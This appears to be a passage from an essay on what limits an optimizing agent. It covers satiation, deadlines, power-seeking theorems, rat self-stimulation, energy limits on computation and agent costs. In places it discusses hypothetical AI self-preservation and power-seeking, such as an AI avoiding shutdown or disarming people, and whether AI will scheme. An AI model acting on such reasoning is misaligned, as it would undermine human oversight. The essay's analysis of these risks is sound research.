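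Even a tiny cost would soon end the checking. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that it has failed, and each recount (with any repairs) cuts that chance to a tenth. The first recount is then worth 0.0000009 and the second a tenth of that. If each recount costs the agent a trillionth of the value of success, it stops after six. Costs therefore limit repeated checking much more easily than they limit the pursuit of an open-ended goal, provided that the agent cares at all about something that checking uses up.

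Another possible fix is to let the agent stop once it is 95% sure it has achieved its goal. The agent would then be satisficing about probability, which has the same problem as other satisficing. Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the AI would choose a way of reaching 95% that humans would find intuitive.

### A quart of milk

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It seems to have no reason to improve its own mind, develop new technology or hoard resources first, because doing so would delay the delivery.

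The argument works until the AI delivers the milk. After that, the AI can still be uncertain whether the delivery succeeded. If it failed, finding out sooner would let the AI try again sooner, so it has the same reason as the paperclip maker to keep checking.

A deadline removes most of that reason. If the goal is milk within the next ten minutes, nothing the AI does after ten minutes can change whether it succeeded. The AI can't be certain of the time either, but checking would help only if the clock were wrong and the milk were also missing. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance, the chance of both is one in a trillion, and almost any energy or computation used for checking would outweigh the benefit.

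An AI with ten minutes to finish its shopping still tries to make success as likely as possible, and it may knock over other shoppers to do so. The short deadline limits what it can do, but a faster AI can do more in the same time. A deadline ten years away would offer little protection. Neither would a goal that renews itself, such as making ten million paperclips every year. At the end of each year, the AI would have no further reason to recount that year's paperclips, but it would still have next year's production to protect. It would have a reason not to provoke people while they could shut down its factory, and a reason to disarm them if it could do so safely.

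AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions that utility maximizers need not want to control everything if they are easily satiated or care only about the near future. The milk and paperclip examples suggest that an agent should have both properties. A paperclip maker with a quota can keep checking forever whether it has met it, unless it also has a deadline. If it has only a deadline, it will use everything it can reach in the time it has.

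### Counting Pac-Man's goals

The steel-mill satisficer shows that a satisficer can choose a drastic plan, but not that it is likely to. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical argument about what agents tend to choose. In its simplified version of Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Going right keeps more outcomes within his reach, so Turner and Tadepalli count it as seeking power.

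Assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every possible way gives six goals. The table shows how likely three kinds of agent are to go right. The noisy chooser follows the formula for costly attention, with $\lambda=1$ and equal prior probabilities. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Cherry | Apple | Ghost | Maximizer | Noisy chooser | Satisficer |
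|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |
| | | **Average** | **67%** | **67%** | **67%** |

The maximizer and the noisy chooser favor going right under four of the six goals. The satisficer favors going right under two and favors neither direction under the other four.

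The proof of the general theorem is a counting argument.

1. Take a goal under which the maximizer goes left, so that death by ghost is worth 10. Swap the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, and it goes right. Swap those of the ghost and the apple instead, and it also goes right.

2. Every goal that sends it left therefore has two partners that send it right, and no two such goals share a partner. At least twice as many goals must favor right as favor left.

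3. More generally, let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes and $p(B\mid\theta)$ the probability that an agent with goal $\theta$ ends up in $B$. If every goal that favors $A$ has $n$ partners of its own that favor $B$, then among all the rearrangements of any goal

$$\#\{\theta: p(B\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta: p(B\mid\theta)<p(A\mid\theta)\}$$

Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing "retargetable" if rearranging the goal can redirect it like this. They prove the inequality for maximizers, noisy choosers, satisficers that pick at random, and agents that minimize their own utility.

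In the bottom row of the table, each agent averages 67% because going right leads to two of the three outcomes. A Pac-Man who ignored utility and picked an outcome at random would also average 67%. The result covers so many agents because the tendency to go right depends on the number of outcomes on each side, not on how hard the agent optimizes. Settling for "good enough" therefore doesn't remove the tendency, but the tendency isn't a sign of a drive for power either.

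The result for satisficers depends on them choosing at random among acceptable options, but Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it examines. Suppose Pac-Man always considers the ghost first. He then goes left whenever the ghost is worth at least 3, which is true for four of the six goals, so the tendency reverses. The theorem does not apply to this Pac-Man, because his choice depends on both the order and the utility of the options. Similarly, a satisficer that always considered a harmless option first would accept it whenever it was good enough, no matter how many drastic options there were.

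### From possible goals to trained systems

The theorem counts every rearrangement of a goal equally. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and that the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgment. He also points out that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent keeps its options open by avoiding ghosts, which it can do without seeking power over anyone.

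Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI. They are not worried about an AI that shares human interests or one that nobody can retarget. But they expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents, and illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a hard Atari game. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward schemes they consider, which are based on the items the player holds. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that changing the rewards could change where it goes. DQN's agent stays in the first room because it can't leave, so its behavior is not evidence of restraint. However, a method that can aim an agent at many goals can also aim it at harmless ones, and the theorem doesn't establish which goals designers will choose or how reliably training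 will instill them.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the argument to training. They model training as an algorithm that produces an optimal policy on the training data for a given set of rewards. This brings the theorem closer to real systems but still assumes that the agent does as well as possible in training.

Turner has become more doubtful. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless AI research changed course. He later criticized his 2021 paper on optimal policies, on which the theorem builds, for treating reward as the thing a trained agent aims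 for. Reward changes an agent's network during training, but the resulting agent need not care about reward. Turner thinks the paper with Tadepalli has the same flaw to a lesser degree, though he still finds its theory beautiful. He has also written that counting arguments provide essentially no evidence that today's training methods will produce AI that schemes against its makers.

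## What stops animals and people from pursuing one thing, and when does it fail?

An animal that has eaten enough usually stops, even with food left in front of it. It stops because food has become worth less to it, not because it has run out of time or is following a satisficer's rule about which option to accept. Biologists explain this by homeostasis, the process of keeping a variable such as body temperature or blood sugar near a target, so that too much is as bad as too little.

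Homeostasis requires a target level, a signal that tracks the distance from it, and a drive that weakens as that distance shrinks. For energy, the signals include the hormones leptin, which rises with the body's store of fat, and ghrelin, which rises with hunger. Both act on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and on neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. Ghrelin makes these neurons more active and leptin makes them less active, so the state of the body affects how rewarding food is.

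### Reward as a shrinking gap

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a model. Each bodily variable $i$ has a current level $h_i$ and a target $h_i^*$. The animal's drive is its overall distance from the targets:

$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

If an outcome changes the levels by $K$, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

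$$r=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

The numbers $m$ and $n$ set how steeply the drive grows with distance. Keramati and Gutkin must assume $n>m>1$ to match the behavior of animals.

Suppose $n=4$ and $m=2$, and an animal is 3 units short of food and 2.5 units short of water. A meal supplies one unit of food and a drink one unit of water. The drive starts at $\sqrt{3^4+2.5^4}\approx10.96$. A meal would lower it to 7.42, for a reward of 3.54, while a drink would lower it only to 9.28, so the animal eats. The table shows what it does next, assuming that it always takes the larger reward.

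| Short of food | Short of water | Reward for a meal | Reward for a drink | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.54 | 1.68 | eat |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.09 | 2.83 | drink |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.13 | 0.58 | eat |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 1.43 | drink |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0 | eat |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.78 | 0 | stop |

The first meal raises the reward for a drink from 1.68 to 2.83, although the animal is as thirsty as before, because in this model a large need reduces the value of meeting a smaller one. Keramati and Gutkin point to experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behavior and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. At the end, the animal is half a unit short of its target for water. Another drink would put it half a unit over, which gains it nothing, and another meal would make it worse off.

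This animal is still a maximizer. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if it discounts future rewards, the behavior that earns it the most reward also minimizes its total discounted distance from the targets. It stops because its utility function has a peak. The agent that valued paperclips at $100\ln(n)$ had no peak and stopped only because making clips took resources, so it made more whenever each clip took fewer. The animal in the table would stop at the same point even if getting food and water took no effort.

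An animal that has eaten enough would not necessarily rest afterward, because it will be hungry again tomorrow. Animals often eat and drink before they have any measurable deficit. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers injected animals with alcohol every day after the same cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. An animal that can learn to do this can also prepare for a food shortage, and a target for blood sugar doesn't limit how much food it stores or how hard it defends the store.

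### When a reward bypasses the signal

The body takes time to digest a meal, so an animal has to judge food by taste and smell before the food takes effect. Experimenters separated the taste of water from its effect on the body by training thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then replacing it with a yellow one. When the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, animals took to pecking it and pecked less as they filled up. A second group received the same amount of water directly in the stomach and never took to pecking the yellow key, although the water would have relieved their thirst. Yet when experimenters split the water between the two routes, when the animals stopped pecking depended only on the total amount.

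Taste therefore did the rewarding and the water in the body did the stopping, which means that a substance can supply one without the other. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but has no calories. For foods loaded with fat, sugar or salt, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ that does not depend on need:

$$r=D(H)-D(H+K)+T$$

With the same $m$ and $n$ as before, a single need and a bonus of $T=6$, an animal that has already reached its target overeats by three meals. These raise its drive by 1, 3 and 5, each less than the bonus. It then stops because every meal also fills it up, and a fourth would raise its drive by 7, more than the bonus.

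If a reward had a bonus but no effect on the body ($K=0$), the animal would have no such reason to stop. Its drive would never change, so the thousandth reward would be worth exactly as much as the first. Food can't be a reward of this kind, but an electric current in the brain comes close.

### Rats at the lever

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received a current through an electrode in its brain. They then let rats trigger the current by pressing a lever. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, they tested 15 rats with electrodes in various places and recorded whether each rat pressed the lever at least once in each 30-second interval. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed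 in 75–92% of the intervals when the lever worked and in 6–21% when it didn't. Two rats with electrodes in part of the midbrain never pressed while the current was on, though they did when it was off.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, asked whether rats ever get enough of electrical brain stimulation that they can give themselves by pressing a pedal. Without any current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour in the box, mostly by accident. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes farther forward in the brain reached a limit. One that pressed 1,000 times when it had an hour a day pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day. Olds called this genuine satiation and found nothing like it in the rats with hypothalamic electrodes.

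He also made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever, and he kept increasing the shock. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation endured far stronger shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without eating.

The best-known result came in 1965, when Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which one lever delivered food and another delivered brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for the stimulation and neglected the food to the point of starvation. The choice was unusually harsh because pressing one lever left less time for the other, and the rats could not eat outside the session. But hunger, a homeostatic drive, should have grown stronger as they starved, and it did not grow strong enough to draw them away from the stimulation.

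### What the rats were after

Later experiments cast doubt on whether animals always prefer brain stimulation to food. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray and colleagues (2017) kept 18 rats at about 90% of their normal weight and let them choose between stimulation and sugar pellets. The rats either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference, depending on the frequency of the current and the amount of sugar.

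The current also doesn't simply destroy the appetite. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that received it continuously for up to six weeks, in a bundle of nerve fibers that earlier rats had worked hard to stimulate. They lost weight at first, but stopped within one to three weeks and then gained it. The paper concludes that this refutes the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. The result does show that a stimulated rat can eat normally, but these rats received the current whatever they did. Unlike the starving rats of 1965, they never had to leave a lever to reach their food.

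Some electrodes seem to have tapped the circuits that make food rewarding, and at these sites hunger still affected how much animals stimulated themselves. Olds found sites where rats pressed faster when hungry and others where they pressed faster after a testosterone injection. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, recorded from neurons in monkeys that responded to food only when the monkeys were hungry. Monkeys would also stimulate that part of the brain themselves, but they did so less when they were full.

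The rats may have kept pressing for some reason other than immediate pleasure. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) tested the role of pleasure in mice, using light to activate only dopamine neurons. Eight mice pressed as much in a second hour as in the first, so they showed no satiety over that time. But when the stimulation lasted for as long as a mouse held the lever down, four mice learned to hold it for less time. Rossi and colleagues concluded that the mice were not pressing for an immediate pleasure, though a delayed one remains possible.

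The psychologist Kent Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that "wanting" a reward and "liking" it depend on partly different brain processes. In one study he cites, people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions too weak to feel, and chose them over salt water. If he is right, an agent can keep pursuing something after it has stopped enjoying it.

Making stimulation painful or harder to get did not always deter these animals. When Rossi and colleagues raised the number of presses needed for a stimulation from one to three and then five, four mice pressed more and received about as many stimulations as before. When each stimulation required five more presses than the last, mice soon cut back. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, every third stimulation came with a shock to the feet. Some mice quickly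 gave up, while others carried on. Enough effort or pain can thus stop an animal even though it never becomes sated, but the amount needed differs from one animal to another.

### Money, status and safety

Few human wants are as self-limiting as thirst. Keramati and Gutkin class money as a secondary reinforcer, which meets no bodily need itself but gains value by leading to things that do. Someone who has just had dinner gets little from a second one but can spend the same money on a coat, school fees or a friend. Money therefore loses value only as fast as its best remaining use does. A person might get enough of each thing they spend money on and still want more money, as long as they can think of another use for it.

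Status and safety are open-ended in other ways. Status depends on comparison, so if two neighbors each want the bigger house, no pair of houses will satisfy both. Pursuing safety resembles the paperclip maker's recounting, since a person can nearly always make ruin a little less likely. Fear fades when a danger passes, but the body has no similar signal that someone's savings would last through the next recession.

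Surveys suggest that more money continues to go with greater well-being far beyond basic needs. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults about how they felt during their daily lives. Both their momentary feelings and their life satisfaction rose linearly with the logarithm of income. The rise was as steep for high earners as for low earners, with no plateau at $75,000 a year, where influential earlier research had found one. A later Killingsworth study, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, found that the rise extends to millionaires. He thinks that any point where money stops making a difference is probably much higher than researchers had believed.

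As with the logarithmic agent's paperclips, each doubling of income is associated with the same gain in happiness, so an extra dollar is associated with a quarter as much gain at $200,000 as at $50,000. The psychologist David Myers, in Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?*, notes that the same data look much flatter when plotted in ordinary dollars. He also cites a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in 17 countries that found very little connection between happiness and wealth beyond $1 million. These findings can both be true, because a curve that rises equally with each doubling looks almost flat over a range of only a few doublings.

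A flattening curve is not a stopping point, however. Suppose a person values weekly income at $b\ln(\text{income})$, earns $w$ dollars an hour and dislikes each hour of work by an amount $c$. Working $h$ hours is then worth

$$b\ln(wh)-ch$$

The best number of hours is where $b/h=c$, so $h=b/c$, which doesn't depend on the wage. With $b=40$ and $c=1$, this person works 40 hours a week whether the wage is $20 or $2,000 an hour, and earns $800 a week at the lower wage and $80,000 at the higher one. The person's dislike of work limits their hours but sets no upper limit on their income. If investments bring in money without any extra work, the person has no reason to refuse it, however much it is.

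People would stop pursuing money because they had enough only if the curve of well-being against income peaked, as the animal's curve does at its target. Killingsworth found no peak. His data don't fully show what people pursue, though, because they compare richer people with poorer ones instead of following what happens when someone gets richer, and people can pursue money for reasons other than how it makes them feel. Many people also turn down extra income because they have other goals, such as seeing their children or sleeping, though most of them still want more money.

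### Where satiation comes from

Having a body is not enough to produce satiation. Olds's rats all got tired and hungry, but whether they became satiated with electrical stimulation depended on where in the brain he had placed the electrode. Intelligence doesn't produce satiation either. Rats don't need much insight to stop eating while food remains, and people use their ability to plan decades ahead partly to find new things to save for.

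Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets both the targets and the steepness of the drive. This would explain why animals become satiated with food, water and warmth, since too much or too little of any of these could harm them. Evolution would not have given rats a target for electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, which their ancestors never experienced, or people a target for money, which is far too recent. An agent with a different history, such as a computer program, would become satiated only with things for which its training or designers had set a level that counts as enough.

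## How tightly does energy limit computation?

A program that keeps optimizing no matter how much it has achieved would still need energy for every step. Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps, but today's chips use far more, so engineering and money limit them long before the laws of physics do.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whichever it held. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy falls by $k\ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. At temperature $T$, this takes heat of at least

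$$E = kT\ln 2$$

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is $1.38\times10^{-23}\times300\times0.693$, or about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules per bit. At this limit, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one meter, could erase $3.5\times10^{20}$ bits.

The limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which never discards information and so can run every step backward, could in principle use less energy than the limit, but ordinary chips are not built this way.

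### How far chips are from the limit

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could ever become and compared this with the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2022. The H100 draws 700 watts and performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is $1.4\times10^{12}$ operations per joule, or about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules per operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. An operation handles many bits, but even if it had to erase a thousand, the chip would be using about 250,000 times the minimum energy.

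Much of that energy goes into moving data. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is $10^{-15}$ joules), while sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. A reliable transistor also needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, because at that minimum random heat would often flip a stored bit.

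To find the ceiling, Ho and colleagues added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

Here $Q_S$ is the energy per switch and $N_T$ is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. In the second term, $N$ is the number of wires, $L$ is their average length, $C_L$ is their capacitance per meter, and $V$ is the voltage. Every quantity is uncertain. For an operation on 4-bit numbers, for example, $N_T$ could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000. With every quantity at the middle of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about $5\times10^{-17}$ joules, so better transistors alone would at most halve the total.

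Ho and colleagues sampled from the ranges many times and estimated a ceiling of about $2.9\times10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's figure. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The efficiency of such chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, and a chip from 2026 would already be nearly three times as efficient as the H100.

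This is a ceiling for one kind of technology. Ho and colleagues leave reversible, optical and analog designs out of their estimate. Engineers have also escaped predicted limits before. In the early 2000s, an industry roadmap predicted that current leaking through idle transistors would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade. It didn't, and in the 2010s chipmakers adopted a new transistor shape that leaked far less.

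### A gigawatt for a year

A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt. Over a year, that comes to $3.2\times10^{16}$ joules, enough to run 1.4 million H100s. The table shows how many 16-bit operations that energy could power if all of it went into computing.

| Hardware | Joules per operation | Operations in a gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $7\times10^{-13}$ | $4.4\times10^{28}$ |
| Estimated ceiling for conventional chips | $3.4\times10^{-15}$ | $9\times10^{30}$ |
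| Landauer's limit, erasing 1,000 bits per operation | $2.9\times10^{-18}$ | $1.1\times10^{34}$ |

A real data center would do less, because it also has to power its cooling, and its chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The forum user backslashN reported a clarification that this includes training after the main stage (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A one-gigawatt data center of H100s could do $10^{26}$ operations in about 20 hours at peak speed, or in two and a half days if the chips averaged a third of their peak.

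At peak efficiency, $10^{26}$ operations take about 20 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $2 million at the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues give for American industry in 2023. Chips cost much more than the power to run them. An H100 sold for about $30,000 that year, and the electricity to run it for five years would cost about $3,000. If chips became much cheaper, electricity would make up a larger share of the total cost, and the ceiling on efficiency would then limit how far the price of computing could fall.

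Even if operations per joule reach a ceiling, better algorithms can also let an AI system do more with each operation. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, although he still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations for the same result saves as much energy as a chip that is ten times as efficient.

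### Thinking on twenty watts

The human brain makes up less than 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, that comes to about 19 watts. An H100 GPU draws as much power as 35 brains, and a gigawatt could power 50 million.

It is hard to say how many operations the brain gets for its energy, because there is no agreed way to translate a neuron's activity into arithmetic. At the efficiency of an H100 chip, the brain's 20 watts would support 28 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At body temperature, Landauer's limit would allow the same power to erase almost $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second, so the brain could be much more efficient than the chip without exceeding the limit.

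The human brain runs on about twenty watts, which is evidently enough for long-range planning, scientific research and obsession. Some people have been dangerously single-minded, so thermodynamics does not rule out such behavior even at that power.

Brains do respond to a shortage of energy, though. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they were at 85% of their normal weight, while a control group ate freely. All the mice could eat until they were full before the recordings, so the experiment measured the effects of long-term scarcity rather than immediate hunger.

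The researchers then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched a film of natural scenes. The currents that excite these neurons were 29% smaller in the underfed mice, and Padamsey and colleagues calculated that the cells used 29% less ATP, the molecule that fuels them, to pump the charge back out. The comparison used 35 neurons from well-fed mice and 29 from underfed ones. A separate experiment with a fluorescent ATP sensor, in 10 well-fed and 9 underfed mice, confirmed that the underfed mice used ATP more slowly. These currents account for about 57% of the energy that gray matter spends on electrical signals, so a 29% cut would save about a sixth of that energy if it applied throughout gray matter.

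The neurons fired as often as before because their resting voltage had moved closer to the level at which they fire, and incoming current had a larger effect. But random fluctuations also set them off more easily. A neuron in the visual cortex typically responds most to edges at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice the range of angles that triggered a response was 32% wider.

Padamsey and colleagues tested whether this affected behavior by putting 28 mice in a water maze, where they had to tell two striped patterns apart to find a hidden platform. The underfed mice learned the task as well as the others and performed equally well when the angles of the stripes differed by 10 degrees. They did worse at 7.5 degrees, but at 5 degrees the groups did not differ significantly. Underfed mice given the hormone leptin for ten days regained their normal precision in the recordings, although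 they were still short of food. The brain was therefore responding to a signal about the body's fat reserves and had not simply run out of energy.

The result may not hold for all mice, because a later study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, reports that food restriction affects the cortex differently in males and females. But the male mice are still a good physical example of what happens to an agent when attention takes a lot of energy. They could no longer make fine distinctions but could still make coarse ones, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they cared less about getting out of the water.

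Scarcity may even sharpen the pursuit of food. Padamsey and colleagues suggest that a hungry brain might use less energy on vision overall and still see food more precisely. They did not test how precisely their mice saw food, but they cite earlier research in which hunger selectively changed the cortex's response to images related to food. Fruit flies cut back further when food is scarce, shutting down the pathways they need for long-term memory. When experimenters switched these pathways back on, the flies' memory recovered, but fewer of the flies survived.

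### What an hour of an agent's work costs

A company's bill for running AI agents covers chips, buildings and the supplier's profit as well as energy. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether that bill might keep agents from doing long tasks even once they are capable of them.

Ord used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the money an agent needs to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. If an agent needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon, its work costs $10 an hour.

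Each agent has a budget at which its hourly cost is lowest. At that point, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $40 an hour, while xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents. A human engineer cost $120. Spending more than that budget lets an agent complete longer tasks, but raises its hourly cost. Near the limit of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour ones. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord found moderate evidence that these costs are rising exponentially. He warned that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were probably too high, since METR had estimated them from an older and more expensive model.

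The main reply to Ord is based on the cost of individual tasks. When GPT-5 succeeded at a task that takes a person one to two hours, the run typically cost only $1.29. Ord's method gives a much higher figure because it divides the budget by a time horizon of under two hours. That budget has to be large enough for a four-hour task, since a model's horizon rises partly because it completes some tasks much longer than the horizon itself.

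On this task-by-task measure, successful work near a model's horizon costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share has not risen as models have improved. Even with spending on each task capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of the tasks agents can do has doubled about every three months, which differs little from the trend without a cap. The cost figures leave out failed attempts. Including them makes some models look considerably more expensive, but the share still shows no upward trend.

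The reply is the better guide to what most users pay, because someone who hires an agent for a one-hour task doesn't need a budget for a four-hour one. Ord is still right that the last gains in performance are expensive. He marks the point where a 10% increase in spending extends the time horizon by only 1%, and a user who cares about money has good reason to stop near that point, unless longer tasks are worth much more to them.

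AI companies now spend heavily on their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, enough to pay the human engineer in METR's data for 20 hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, but these are still large sums for agents that finish only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. As computation achieves more per dollar, people may find so many uses for it that they spend more on it in total.

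### Does thermodynamics forbid extreme optimization?

None of the costs so far depends on the agent's goal. A much stronger claim is that the laws of physics rule out extreme optimizers such as the paperclip maximizer altogether. One attempt to derive this describes a mind as a list of numbers $Z_k$ that changes at each step:

$$Z_{k+1} = \alpha\,(Z_k\odot Z_k) + C - \beta Z_k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number is multiplied by itself, and $C$ is the influence of the environment. The quantity $\alpha$ is how efficiently the mind turns energy into useful information, and $\beta$ is how quickly it loses information and produces entropy. According to the argument, a mind decays whenever $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, and an extreme goal would push $\beta$ above $\alpha$ before the mind became dangerous, because such a goal requires very elaborate models of the world and provokes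 a lot of resistance.

The argument fails for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with AI:

- It defines $\alpha$ as information per unit of energy and $\beta$ as entropy per unit of time. Asking which is greater is like asking whether a car's fuel economy is greater than its speed.

- The equation doesn't imply the rule about decay. Take a mind with a single number, $Z=10$, and let $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$ and $C=0$. The next value is $100-20=80$, so the mind grows although $\beta$ is twice $\alpha$. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $Z=0.5$, it drops to zero at once although $\alpha$ is greater.

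- Nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in an AI system, so the claim that extreme goals make $\beta$ grow faster is an assumption. It is also the whole conclusion.

Landauer's limit does support the more careful claim that no ordinary, irreversible computer can search through everything. Running on a gigawatt for a year, such a computer could erase at most $1.1\times10^{37}$ bits at room temperature. If it had to find the best combination of 130 yes-or-no decisions by checking all of the roughly $1.4\times10^{39}$ combinations, and erased just one bit per check, the search would take more than 120 years. Ten more decisions would make it about a thousand times longer.

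An agent that needed an exhaustive search to succeed would fail, however efficient its chips were. But agents rarely need one, because they can often find an excellent plan by sampling, as in the simulation by Ortega and colleagues. Erasing a bit also gives off the same heat whatever goal the agent is pursuing.

### How much computation, and for what

An energy limit caps how much an agent can compute in total. Whether the agent is single-minded depends on what it uses that computation for, which can change independently of the amount.

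*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by having AI companies disclose what they use their chips for and move some of those chips to other work. In its example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing power for research on making AI more capable. Under the proposal, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The company could keep all its chips and use as much electricity as before. A cap on its electricity, by contrast, would let it protect the research by cutting the computing that serves customers.

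A tighter limit on total energy can even make an agent look more single-minded. Suppose an agent has two goals. Spending $x$ units of energy on the first is worth $100\ln(1+x)$, and each unit spent on the second is worth 1. The next unit spent on the first goal is worth $100/(1+x)$, which stays above 1 until $x=99$. With 1,000 units, the agent spends 99 on the first goal and 901 on the second. With only 99 units, it spends them all on the first, and an observer could not tell that it had a second goal.

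## Why do organizations chase a target past the point where it pays?

If limited resources restrain any agent, they should restrain a company, which has many goals, limited attention and bills to pay. The best-known statement of this view is *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things and never agree on a single utility function. Each group settles for an acceptable level of what it cares about, such as sales, inventory or profit. When two goals conflict, the firm attends to one and then the other. Managers look for a better way of working mainly when the firm misses a goal, and they stop at the first remedy that is good enough.

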